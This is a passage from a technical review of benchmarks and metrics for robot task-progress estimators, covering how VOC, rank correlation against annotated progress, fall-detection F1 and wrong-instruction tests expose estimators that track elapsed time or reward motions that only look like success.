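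On the tea set, the Robo-Dopamine preview has a VOC of 0.96 and a consistency score of −0.41. It gives much more credit for placing the cup last than for placing it first. Liu and colleagues see this as a dependence on order that could distort training, because identical steps would get different weights.

Part of the effect may come from the model's output scale, which expresses each gain as a fraction of the distance remaining. If a task has four equal steps, the first covers a quarter of the remaining distance, the second a third, the third a half and the last all of it. Even a perfect estimator on this scale would score only about 0.15 for consistency if each step appeared equally often in each position. The measured −0.41 is well below that, so the scale does not explain all of the inconsistency. Converting the outputs to ordinary progress values before comparing them would show how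 much inconsistency remains.

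## How can ordering be scored when progress stalls or goes backwards?

When a robot drops a bowl, an accurate progress estimate falls, and VOC penalises the fall because it compares every prediction with elapsed time. One remedy is to have people annotate how progress changed during the attempt, then compare the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of those annotations. Another is to keep VOC for clean successes and add separate tests for stalls, setbacks and recoveries.

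The first remedy, scoring against true progress, swaps the two scores in the earlier ten-frame example where the bowl falls to the floor. The accurate estimator now scores 1 and the clock predictor scores 0.02. But this requires someone to decide what the true progress was.

### A reference built from stages and mistakes

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Every recording ends in success, but 263 contain a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Annotators marked where each stage of the task begins and ends and which frames belong to a mistake. A formula turns those marks into progress values.

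Each stage gets a fixed share of the total, estimated from how long it takes in mistake-free recordings. Within a stage, the reference rises at a constant rate until a mistake begins. It then falls by β per frame:

β = min(α, v/L)

Here α is the rise per frame before the mistake, v is the progress just before the mistake, and L is the mistake's length in frames. During the mistake, the reference therefore falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. Afterward, it climbs steeply enough to reach the stage's usual end value.

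Suppose the reference has been rising by 0.002 per frame and stands at 0.5 when a bottle slips. A 50-frame mistake lowers it to 0.4, and a 150-frame mistake lowers it to 0.2. The drop depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much progress the robot lost. Elapsed time still determines the values between annotations, but it is subtracted during mistakes.

The score is Spearman's correlation between the predictions and this reference, with tied ranks averaged. On a recording whose reference always rises, this score equals VOC. Wang and colleagues used it to compare their model, REMORA, with SARM after training both on the same reference. On the parcel task, REMORA scored 0.999 and SARM 0.988. On the bottle task, SARM scored higher (0.978 against 0.959), although REMORA's average error was slightly smaller (3.3 percentage points against 3.5).

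The comparison does not include ordinary VOC, so the effect of changing the reference is unknown. The effect is probably small, because only 1 of the 196 parcel recordings and 25 of the 120 bottle recordings in the test set contain mistakes. A clock predictor would score exactly 1 on the other 95 bottle recordings, so it would match SARM's 0.978 if it averaged 0.89 on the 25 with mistakes.

A clock could easily match that. Bottle recordings with mistakes contain about 90 mistaken frames on average. If a 600-frame recording had a single 90-frame mistake in the middle, a clock would score roughly 0.92 to 0.96, depending on how quickly the reference recovers. An annotated reference therefore does little to reveal an estimator that only tracks elapsed time, unless the benchmark reports recordings with mistakes separately.

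### A reference built from labelled moments

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does report them separately. Its Video Progress Benchmark has 3,515 test videos, nearly all of real robots, and about 40% contain at least one setback. To get enough setbacks, the team deliberately made a robot miss grasps, drop objects, collide with things and handle the wrong object.

An annotator reads the instruction and divides the task into milestones, usually running from 0 to 100%. The annotator then marks the moments when something changes, about 12 per video, and gives each a value from −100 to 100. Zero is the starting scene, 100 is a finished task, and negative values are for scenes worse than the start, such as one with a bowl on the floor. Linear interpolation between the labelled moments gives values for the remaining frames.

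Progress Rank Correlation (PRC) is Spearman's correlation between the predictions and this filled-in curve, averaged over videos. Because a person chooses each value, a brief but serious drop can lower the labeled progress more than a long fumble, which the ReSTEP formula does not allow. Linear interpolation still assumes that progress changes at a constant rate between labels.

The table shows results on tasks that the team's own model, VLAC-CUT, was not trained on. "GVL, in order" uses nearly the same prompt as GVL but shows the frames in chronological order. The last column shows how well a model identifies drops in progress between neighbouring labelled moments.

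| Model | VOC, no setbacks | PRC, no setbacks | PRC, with setbacks | Precision on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-CUT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 41% |
| GVL, in order, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 19% |
| GVL, in order, GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 15% |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 15% |
| Robometer | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 12% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 10% |
| GVL, shuffled, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 10% |
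| TOPReward | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 11% |

On videos without setbacks, VOC and PRC differ by less than 0.01 for every model. Annotation adds almost nothing for these videos, which supports using elapsed time as the reference when the robot succeeds without setbacks.

Every score is lower on videos with setbacks, but the ranking barely changes. Of the 12 model set-ups tested, only Robo-Dopamine and shuffled GVL with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are next to each other in the ranking, swap places. At the top, the gap between VLAC-CUT and the best chronological version of GVL widens from 0.001 to 0.06. Some of the general decline may come from the videos being harder, which can't be ruled out because Zhai and colleagues do not give VOC for the videos with setbacks.

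The ranking may be stable because models that order clean videos well also follow setbacks well. It may also be stable because most of an imperfect attempt still moves forward, so an estimate that generally rises gets most of the available score. The last column supports the second explanation. For this column, the evaluators rank all pairs of neighbouring labelled moments by how much the prediction falls, then measure how highly the pairs with a real fall in progress are ranked. A random ranking scores about the share of pairs with a real fall. Several models score around 10%, which is probably not far above that share, and the chronological version of GVL, with a PRC of 0.78, reaches only 19%.

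Chronological prompting scores much higher than shuffling here, even on videos with setbacks. Ma and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, when removing the shuffle made successes and failures look alike. The newer VLMs may rely less on frame position, but a clock predictor's PRC on the same videos would help show how much of the advantage comes from following the task.

Part of VLAC-CUT's lead may come from fitting the annotators' conventions, because it was trained on labels made under the same annotation scheme. TOPReward's VOC of 0.29 is far below the 0.94 that Liu and colleagues measured on their own videos, and a difference in implementation may explain part of that gap.

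### Separate tests for retries

The second remedy keeps VOC unchanged but applies it only to attempts without mistakes. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) criticises VOC for assessing mainly optimal attempts and adds a test of whether a model ranks better actions above worse ones. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* has a fuller set of tests focused on retries, using 20 held-out recordings for each of four tasks: picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel and using a drawer.

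For each retry, annotators mark the frame where the robot begins to correct its mistake. The progress estimate should fall before that frame and rise after it. "Pre > Retry" is the share of retries in which the average prediction over the preceding 30 frames, about one second, is higher than the prediction at the marked frame. "Post > Retry" makes the same comparison with the following 30 frames. Drop AUC tests whether large drops in the estimate occur near retries more than elsewhere in the recording.

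The table also includes the accuracy of judging success from the final prediction. RECAP-Value is a reimplementation of Amin and colleagues' value function, and ReTVL is the paper's proposed model.

| Model | VOC, clean successes | Success or failure | Drop AUC | Pre > Retry | Post > Retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.844 | 0.264 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
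| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.372 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer has the highest VOC but the lowest Pre > Retry. In fewer than one in ten retries, its estimate was lower at the start of the correction than just before it. Its success detection is also good, so checking only the ordering of clean videos and the final estimate would not show that its estimate rarely drops at a retry.

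Post > Retry is much less informative than Pre > Retry. All four models score above 0.8 on Post > Retry, and a clock predictor would score 1 on it but 0 on Pre > Retry. The two measures are useful only as a pair, much like VOC and the backward half of Cycle-VOC.

ReTVL has an advantage because it trained on 30 recordings per task with the same kind of retry marks. It learned from comparisons that required moments near a retry to score lower than those before and after. An alternative version learned from time labels edited to fall around each retry. Its VOC was slightly higher (0.994 versus 0.987), but its Pre > Retry was lower (0.486 versus 0.740). Selecting by VOC would therefore have favoured the version that misses more mistakes.

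These tests cover only slips that the robot quickly corrects. The annotation rules exclude failed corrections, collisions, objects that fall out of reach, and long detours such as grasping the wrong object first.

### Marking the direction but not the amount

If a cup slips from the gripper on its way to a shelf and lands back on the table, it is easy to tell that progress has dropped but hard to tell how much remains. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bases its annotations on the easier kind of judgement. Its dataset keeps 72,592 of about 100,000 recordings of real robots, and nearly 47,000 of those kept are failures.

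Annotators look for four kinds of event, each of which limits what an estimator may predict relative to a chosen earlier moment:

- During a stall, the estimate should stay about the same.
- During a setback with recovery, it should be lower than both before the loss and after the recovery.
- If the robot makes no further progress before the recording ends, the estimate should not exceed its earlier level.
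- After a setback without recovery, it should stay below its earlier level.

The model learns from these comparisons and from ordinary time labels on clean successes. Nie and colleagues tested three versions on 46 simulated attempts with an unrecovered setback. The version trained further on time labels alone satisfied 42% of the comparisons, the version trained on both satisfied 54%, and the version trained on comparisons alone satisfied 59%. But the comparisons-only version's predictions varied by only 0.002 within a recording on average, against 0.51 for the version trained on both. A test based only on direction can therefore give a high score to an estimator whose output is almost constant, and so can VOC.

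*World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of both remedies. It reports VOC on expert demonstrations and introduces Suboptimal-Value-Bench, a set of 800 imperfect recordings from several robots with human-labeled frames. According to Nie and colleagues, the benchmark converts marked periods of hesitation and retrying into reference curves.

Stalls and reversals are scored separately. The results site Wizwand lists scores for Wang, Li and colleagues' model on three robot set-ups, with errors of 0.04 to 0.07 during hesitation and a "Retry-VOC" of 0.75 to 0.79. Its ordinary VOC on expert demonstrations is 0.92 to 0.99. Error suits hesitation better than rank correlation, which is undefined when the reference is flat throughout.

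### Whether a missed grasp is a loss

If the gripper closes beside the bowl without grasping it, opens, and tries again, the progress estimate should stay level. The bowl has not moved, so no condition of the task has changed, and Event2Reward's rules count a failed grasp as a setback only if the robot was already holding the object.

The other three schemes would lower the progress value after a failed grasp. ReSTEP counts an empty grasp as a mistake, so its reference falls. The Video Progress Benchmark's instructions list failed grasps among the moments when progress reverses. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* expects progress to fall before the robot corrects a missed grasp. An estimator that reports the task state exactly would pass under the first scheme but lose marks under these three.

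As with RoboValue's recovery test, the disagreement is about what counts as progress. If progress means the conditions already met, a missed grasp doesn't lower it. If it means closeness to finishing, a missed grasp does lower it, because the robot needs time to approach the bowl again and may also be less likely to succeed. A benchmark has to state which definition it uses, because otherwise its scores mix perception errors with differences in definition.

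### How far progress should fall

Even when annotators agree that progress was lost, the score can depend heavily on how much they judge was lost. In the ten-frame example, they might lower the labels of the last two frames from 0.8 to 0.75, 0.45 or 0.05. The same clock predictor would then score 0.96, 0.71 or 0.02, respectively.

The choice of how far the reference falls also affects the scores of good estimators. If the reference falls to 0.05 and an estimator falls to 0.45, perhaps because it counts a bowl still within reach as partial progress, the estimator scores 0.71, even though it detected the setback at the right moment and differs only in the size of the drop. The oracle in RoboValue's recovery test makes the extreme choice of falling to zero after any failure, while Event2Reward's comparisons don't specify the size of the drop.

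### Stalls and ties

Annotated progress stays flat during a stall, so the stalled frames tie. By the earlier formula for tied groups, a clock predictor still scores 0.94 on a long video in which the robot is stuck for half the time and progresses steadily for the rest, and 0.70 if the robot is stuck for 80% of the time. Ranking against annotated progress is therefore much better at detecting a clock predictor when the robot goes backwards than when it stalls.

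An accurate estimator can get the same score as the clock. Suppose its predictions are correct except for random variations during the stall that are too small to overlap with its predictions before or after. Spearman's correlation gives all the tied reference frames one average rank, so the order of the predictions within the stall doesn't affect the score. Both estimators score 0.89 on the ten-frame stall. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to measure how much each estimate changes while the robot is stuck.

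Keeping the reference flat during a stall is also only one convention. In *Motus2* (2026), a paper on a robot model for dexterous tasks, the value estimate keeps falling while the robot keeps failing. In one attempt, it peaks at 0.60 when a phone is inside its box, then drops to −0.26 as the robot repeatedly fails to close the lid. A state-based reference would stay level because the phone is still in the box, so the falling estimate would score badly against it, even though it is more useful for deciding when to give up.

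### Agreement and cost

For *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, three people independently marked the same retries and agreed most closely on when the correction started. Their times for it differed by 0.19 seconds on average, compared with 0.51 seconds for the start of the problem and 0.66 seconds for the end of the recovery. The paper therefore uses only the start of the correction for training.

Uncertain boundaries matter more for a reference like ReSTEP's, where the length of a mistake determines how far progress falls. At 30 frames per second, 0.51 seconds is about 15 frames. In the earlier bottle example, adding 15 frames to a 50-frame mistake would increase the fall in progress from 0.10 to 0.13.

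Event2Reward (Nie et al.) compared human annotations of 8,146 recordings with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that they agreed on the main type of event in 88%. Reviewers examined 1,370 recordings with conflicting or incomplete annotations. They supported the human version in 1,079 cases and the model's in 230, found that both needed changes in 47, and left 14 unresolved. These checks cover the type and timing of events, so they don't show that people would agree on how many points to deduct for a dropped bowl.

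Annotators can add sparse marks quickly. Marking retries took an average of 43 seconds per recording, from 22 for the spoon to 57 for the towel. Nie and colleagues annotated the events in five imperfect attempts at a new task in about a minute. The Video Progress Benchmark requires much more annotation, including a task plan and, at each labelled moment, a progress value with written descriptions of the scene and the action.

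Another model can supply the labels instead. Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered manual progress labels too costly for *VICTR*'s training data, so they used Robo-Dopamine's estimates and checked them against human annotations. This is a sensible way to train an estimator, but a benchmark that used such labels as its reference would count the labelling model's mistakes as correct answers.

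## Do estimators notice setbacks in real robot runs?

RRM-Bench-1K tests progress estimators on mistakes that robots made on their own rather than on staged errors. Liang and colleagues built it from recordings of learned policies running on real robots and used it to test 27 estimators, including general-purpose VLMs. None reliably tracked losses of progress, and some with a high VOC did especially badly.

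The recordings come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs policies on standard tasks. The benchmark has 1,117 videos covering 52 tasks on five types of robot. Up to three cameras filmed each rollout, and some videos repeat part of a rollout with a narrower instruction, so the published counts imply fewer than 220 separate rollouts.

### Labels that withdraw credit

For each task, Liang and colleagues list the conditions that earn credit and the rule for keeping it in each case. The robot loses credit for an object that has to stay in place if the object falls out, but keeps credit for a required action after moving on. Annotators then mark completions, failed attempts, losses and retries in the video, and a program converts the marks into a progress curve called the task-state reference.

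A second curve, the action-history reference, adds credit for each completed action and never subtracts any. In one rollout, a robot putting books back on a shelf sweeps a shelved book and the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds. The task-state reference drops to 0, but the action-history reference ends at 0.25. The two references end at different values in 73 rollouts, more than a third of the total.

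The labelling program gives temporary credit while the robot attempts a step and withdraws it if the attempt fails, which affects all the results below. A reach that misses the bowl therefore makes the labelled progress rise and then fall, even if the bowl never moves. Of the 1,702 falls in the main test, 863 mark the end of a failed attempt. An estimator that counts only completed conditions would miss all 863, so its low score would partly reflect a different definition of progress, as with the missed grasps in other benchmarks.

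### Four sets of difficult cases

Liang and colleagues collected four contrast sets, each of which separates real progress from something that usually accompanies it:

- In the first set, the robot makes the right motion without the right effect. One robot makes a watering motion but no water reaches the plant, and the can later tips over. Six of the nine estimators plotted for this rollout kept or raised their estimate after the failed watering.
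- In the second set, the robot breaks a constraint in the instruction. One robot grasps, carries and releases a product correctly but puts it in the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate rose to full completion, and only VLAC-CUT's ended near zero.
- The third set covers achievements that are later lost, as with the books. Five of nine estimators dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell, while VLAC-CUT's estimate ended higher than before.
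- In the fourth set, the camera misses the decisive moment. A robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but its wrist camera faces the drawer front. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final estimate of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera.

In the first three sets, the benchmark specifies only which of two outcomes should score higher, so it can test estimators with different output scales. In the fourth set, the right response is to report that the evidence is insufficient.

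### Did progress rise or fall over this second?

The main test samples each video once per second and checks whether the estimate moved in the right direction between neighbouring frames. It follows RoboPulse++, a set of 2,244 labelled intervals that *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) introduced to test whether estimators can tell rising progress from falling progress. Liang and colleagues count an unchanged estimate as wrong. They leave out steps where the task-state reference is flat, so the test does not penalise an estimator whose output keeps climbing while the robot is stuck.

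Of the 17,381 steps in the test, 1,702 (9.8%) are falls. Accuracy is misleading with so few falls. A predictor that always predicts "rising" never detects a setback but is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate estimator tested.

For the falls alone, precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the estimator detects. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is high only when both are high.

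When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two neighbouring frames at a time, it detected drops in task progress with a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.36, for an F1 of 0.34. It caught roughly 600 of the drops and raised about 1,250 false alarms.

Liang and colleagues also report Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. The always-rising predictor scores 0.474, higher than half of the 18 specialised estimators tested with a single camera. The F1 score for falls is more useful because the always-rising predictor gets zero on it.

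A simple control for falling F1 is a predictor that always answers "falling". It has a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Five of the 18 specialised estimators score below that.

### VOC beside falling F1

The table compares VOC (the Pearson version) on successful rollouts with performance on falls. The two general-purpose VLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received all the sampled frames of a video in order. PRIMO-R1 is trained to reason about progress in video.

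| Estimator | VOC | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Flora | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| PRIMO-R1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
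| GVL, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| VLAC-CUT | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| RynnValue, 4B | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| TOPReward, 8B | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The elapsed-time control has the best VOC and the worst falling F1. Among the specialised learned estimators, RoboReward has one of the highest VOC scores but detects only 4% of falls, while VLAC-CUT has the best falling F1 and a middling VOC.

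VOC gives some indication of how well an estimator detects falls. Across the 18 specialised estimators, its rank correlation with falling F1 is 0.38. In 52 of the 153 pairs, the estimator with the higher VOC has the lower falling F1, so choosing by VOC would pick the better one about two times in three. The rank correlation is higher among the seven general-purpose VLMs, at 0.71, but that is a small group.

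### Three ways to miss a fall

RoboReward's output stayed the same on 73% of the steps, probably because it has only five grades and most changes over one second are too small to shift it to a different grade.

Most specialised estimators have the opposite problem and predict falls too often. Fifteen of the 18 predicted a fall in progress on 14% to 44% of steps, although progress really fell on only 9.8%. When progress was rising, the median specialised estimator predicted a fall on a quarter of steps. TOPReward did so on 44% of them, so its recall of 0.50 on real falls is barely better than it would get by predicting falls at random at that rate.

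General-purpose VLMs that received the whole video predicted a fall on only 2% to 4% of the steps and detected 8% to 24% of the real falls. Their prompt said that a rollout can end in failure and that elapsed time does not prove completion, so a lack of instructions does not explain the low recall. The falls they did predict were much more trustworthy, however. About three quarters of those predicted by GPT-6.1 Sol were real.

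Liang and colleagues also showed the VLMs two neighbouring frames at a time and required them to choose whether progress rose or fell. This raised recall and lowered precision for all seven VLMs. GPT-6.1 Sol's recall rose from 0.24 to 0.36, while its precision fell from 0.74 to 0.33. The forced choice is therefore better suited to users who care more about catching setbacks than avoiding false alarms.

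Some specialised estimators were at a disadvantage because they do not produce an estimate every second. Robometer and RynnValue rated eight frames spread over the video, more than eight seconds apart in a one-minute recording, and the researchers filled the gaps by interpolation. Sparse output cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Flora produces an estimate every second and its falling F1 is still only 0.25.

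### Drops are easier than wrong destinations

Recall for setbacks with one cause means little by itself, because an estimator that predicts drops in progress at random on a quarter of all steps will detect about a quarter of the setbacks from every cause. Liang and colleagues therefore compare recall for each cause with the share of all steps on which the estimator predicts a drop.

Every general-purpose VLM exceeded its own base rate by 10 to 36 percentage points on the 704 falls that followed a drop or a failed release. On the 54 falls that followed a placement in the wrong spot, none exceeded its base rate by more than 4 points, and the VLMs that received the whole video detected at most 6% of these falls.

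A dropped object looks like a setback whatever the task is, but a neat placement in the wrong basket looks like success unless it is checked against the instruction. Some specialised estimators did better on wrong placements, with Robometer exceeding its base rate by 19 points, but none detected more than half of them.

The results were most encouraging for losses of a completed condition. Robometer detected 55% of them, 40 percentage points above its base rate, and a preview version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68%. RoboReward detected none, and VLAC-CUT detected only 15%, although it had the best overall falling F1 among specialised estimators. These percentages are based on 66 falls from seven rollouts, so one unusual rollout could change them considerably.

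Another comparison suggests that some VLMs count an action as progress even when it does not advance the task. On 922 steps, the action history advanced but the task state did not. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 compared neighbouring frames, they predicted a rise in progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often on these steps than on steps where neither the action history nor the task state changed.

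Elapsed time also affects the estimates. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 rollouts that included a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 estimators, the output correlated more closely with time than with task state on most of these rollouts. The effect is usually slight, since the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every estimator.

### Ranking whole rollouts

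Estimators are much better at judging how a rollout ended than at following what happened along the way. Liang and colleagues examined 28 tasks in which some rollouts got further than others. Within a task, the rollout with the highest final estimate was also the most complete in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora, compared with 44% for a random choice.

Final estimates also work well for filtering out failed runs. About 47% of all rollouts completed the task, compared with 93% of the top tenth by RoboReward's final estimate and 100% of the top tenth by Robometer's. RoboReward is therefore useful for discarding failed recordings, even though it is poor at detecting setbacks during a run. A single overall ranking of estimators would not show this difference.

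Some estimators are unsafe to use as filters. The researchers measured false credit on 34 failed rollouts in which the robot made a motion without achieving its effect or broke a constraint. A failed rollout received false credit if its final estimate reached the median for completed rollouts of the same task. An estimator that cannot tell failures from successes should give false credit about half the time.

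| Estimator | Failed rollouts given false credit |
|---|---|
| Flora | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| VLAC-CUT | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| VLAC, 8B | 72% |

VLAC-CUT's result is surprising, given its lead on falling F1. TOPReward's result may partly reflect the set-up, because the test rescaled its outputs within each video, so even a failed rollout can end near 1. *Robometer* compared whole rollouts without this rescaling, and TOPReward still ranked them poorly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.13 compared with 0.64 for Robometer. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to be the only problem.

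### When the camera misses the setback

An estimator cannot respond to lost progress that the video does not show. Liang and colleagues labelled 715 videos as giving enough evidence to judge the task, 374 as giving partial evidence and 28 as giving too little. When they compared good and poor views of the same rollouts, macro-F1 was lower on the poor views for 24 of the 26 estimators they could test this way, by up to 0.13.

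None of the estimators had a way to indicate that a video showed too little to judge progress. On 22 videos with no view of the task, most VLMs that had to choose between a rise and a fall still reported progress on more than half of the steps. When the same VLMs received the whole video, their estimates stayed nearly constant, which is sensible without evidence but counts as an error in the direction test.

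Adding cameras helped some estimators considerably. On 205 clips filmed by three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol, when comparing neighbouring frames, had a falling F1 of 0.35 with the main camera and 0.51 with all three. Robo-Dopamine also improved, partly because it is designed for three different views and the single-camera test repeated one image in every slot. Flora, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve. Some of the missed falls therefore come from camera placement, and a better estimator alone would not fix them.

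### An alarm for drops and stalls

A failure alarm only has to respond at some point during a failed rollout, and *Robometer* provides evidence that progress estimates can sometimes do this. The team tested 100 rollouts of seven tasks by a single-armed robot, in scenes absent from the training data. Thirty succeeded and 70 failed. Half of the failures were irreversible events such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early.

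The alarm goes off when Robometer's moving-window correlation with time, usually calculated over five predictions, falls below −0.5. A drop triggers it by making the estimate decline steeply. During a stall, the estimate has no trend, so the alarm depends on small variations that happen to point downwards. If those variations are random and independent, each window of five has about a 20% chance of triggering the alarm, so a long stall will probably trigger it eventually.

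The final verdict also uses Robometer's separate prediction of whether the task has succeeded, which overrides the alarm. Averaged over the seven tasks, this combination detected 77% of failures and passed 70% of successes. RoboReward detected 69% of failures and passed 63% of successes. VLAC detected 95% of failures but passed only 10% of successes, and GPT-5-mini detected only 20% of failures but passed every success.

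These rates are more informative than the F1 scores that the paper emphasises. One comparison method detected no failures but has an average F1 of 0.48, which would be impossible if F1 measured failure detection. The score appears to measure how well that method identifies successes.

Robometer would be hard to rely on for unattended monitoring. If a robot failed in 10 of every 100 rollouts, then at the reported rates Robometer would correctly flag about 8 failures and wrongly flag 27 successes, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Performance also varied by task. On towel folding, it detected 54% of failures and passed 56% of successes, which is little better than chance.

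The paper illustrates the alarm with six examples, including a dropped object, a spill, a stall and a robot that moves back and forth without finishing. In the drop and the spill, predicted progress rises and then falls sharply soon after the event. These examples show that predicted progress can reflect a setback, but the researchers hand-picked them and used a window of nine predictions for the spill and five for the others. The researchers do not report separate detection rates for drops and stalls, or how long the alarm usually takes to go off.

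Robometer detects 77% of failed rollouts, even though its recall on individual falls in RRM-Bench-1K is only 26%. These results are compatible because a failed rollout usually gives the alarm several chances to go off, and the success prediction also helps detect failures. *Robometer* notes that any estimator working from video alone may be unable to detect a weakening grip or a rising contact force until the effects become visible.

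## Can behaviour that only looks like the task earn a high score?

A robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet may open the upper one instead. If it moves smoothly, the video resembles a good demonstration because the gripper still reaches a handle, closes on it and pulls. An estimator that responds only to the motion will raise its prediction from 0 to 1, as it would for the correct drawer, while one that checks which drawer is moving will stay at 0. On successful demonstrations, both estimators' predictions rise steadily and get a VOC of 1, so an ordering test that uses only successful demonstrations can't distinguish them.

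Adding the wrong-drawer video doesn't help if the evaluator still scores it by frame order. The motion-only estimator gets another 1, while the correct estimator, whose output is constant, gets zero or no score. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. To detect whether an estimator gives credit for this, an evaluator has to check how high the estimate goes when the object doesn't match the instruction.

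### One video, two instructions

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, ran this kind of test on 500 videos from the robot simulator ManiSkill. Each scene has two objects on a table, and the robot picks up and places one of them. They paired every video with the correct instruction and with one that names the other object. According to simulator records, the gripper never approaches the other object, so progress under the wrong instruction should stay at zero.

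They report VOC under the correct instruction and two measures that use the wrong one. Suppression is the share of the video during which the estimate does not rise under the wrong instruction. The gap is the average final estimate under the correct instruction minus the average peak under the wrong one. A clock predictor gets 0 on both. The table includes three VLMs trained to estimate robot progress: LRM, R²VLM and the model from *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026).

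| Estimator | VOC | Suppression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Robometer | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| TOPReward, 32B | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| R²VLM | 0.92 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| LRM | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| GVL-style prompt, 27B VLM | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| ARS, same 27B VLM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Robometer orders the correct videos almost perfectly, but its estimate also rises 76% of the time under the wrong instruction. R²VLM's average peak estimate for the wrong object is slightly higher than its average final estimate for the right one.

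Suppression and the gap each have a weakness. Suppression counts any rise, however small, so an estimator that jitters around a constant would get about 0.5, while a perfectly constant one would get 1. The gap depends on the peak, so one stray high value is penalised as much as a long climb. Under the wrong instruction, TOPReward's estimate rises most of the time but stays low, while the GVL-style prompt's estimate rarely rises but is sometimes high. Only ARS does well on both measures.

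ARS uses a general-purpose VLM in two roles. One agent proposes a timeline of events, and another inspects more frames to check each event before assigning progress. ARS needs the whole recording, so it suits stored data better than live control. Hu and colleagues also used it to audit Robometer's predictions. The corrections removed most of the false credit, raising suppression from 0.240 to 0.915, but VOC barely changed, moving from 0.983 to 0.988.

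Robometer's result is surprising because its training includes wrong instructions. *Robometer* describes pairing a video with an instruction from a different task and setting the target progress to zero. But the training code draws these pairs from a dataset of over a million recordings, so in most pairs the video probably differs from the instruction's original task in scene and action as well as in object. A model can learn to reject such pairs without learning to distinguish two objects on the same table.

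### When people rank the attempts

An attempt can also involve the right object and still be bad. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three estimators with human judgements from RoboArena. In that project, people at several sites run unnamed robot policies and score each rollout from 0 to 100. The comparison covers 723 tasks, with two to six rollouts of each from similar starting conditions. The estimators were ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, which also received an image of the finished task.

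For every pair of rollouts that the person scored differently, the researchers checked whether the estimator also preferred the one with the higher score. Guessing would give an agreement of 0.50. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 on the 427 pick-and-place tasks, but fell to the low or middle 0.60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

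The tool-use category has only 47 tasks. If each supplied one pair, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so a score of 0.52 would be indistinguishable from guessing and 0.62 would be only weak evidence of skill. Extra rollouts reduce the standard error, but pairs from the same task are not independent.

In a video that Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the instruction is to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but the scores from all three estimators keep rising. In another video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land outside the plate. The scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising during the spill.

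Progress estimators and people may disagree partly because they judge different things. A person's score covers care and safety, while a progress estimator might reasonably report that most of the nuts have reached the plate. But this difference doesn't justify the estimator's score for the collision, which the instruction explicitly forbids. It is also a weak defence of GVL, because the prompt told the VLM to lower the score for unsafe or undesired behaviour.

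### The effect of adding up the scores

Tian and colleagues rank rollouts by summing each estimator's scores over all frames, so the ranking depends on the length of the video as well as on what the robot achieves.

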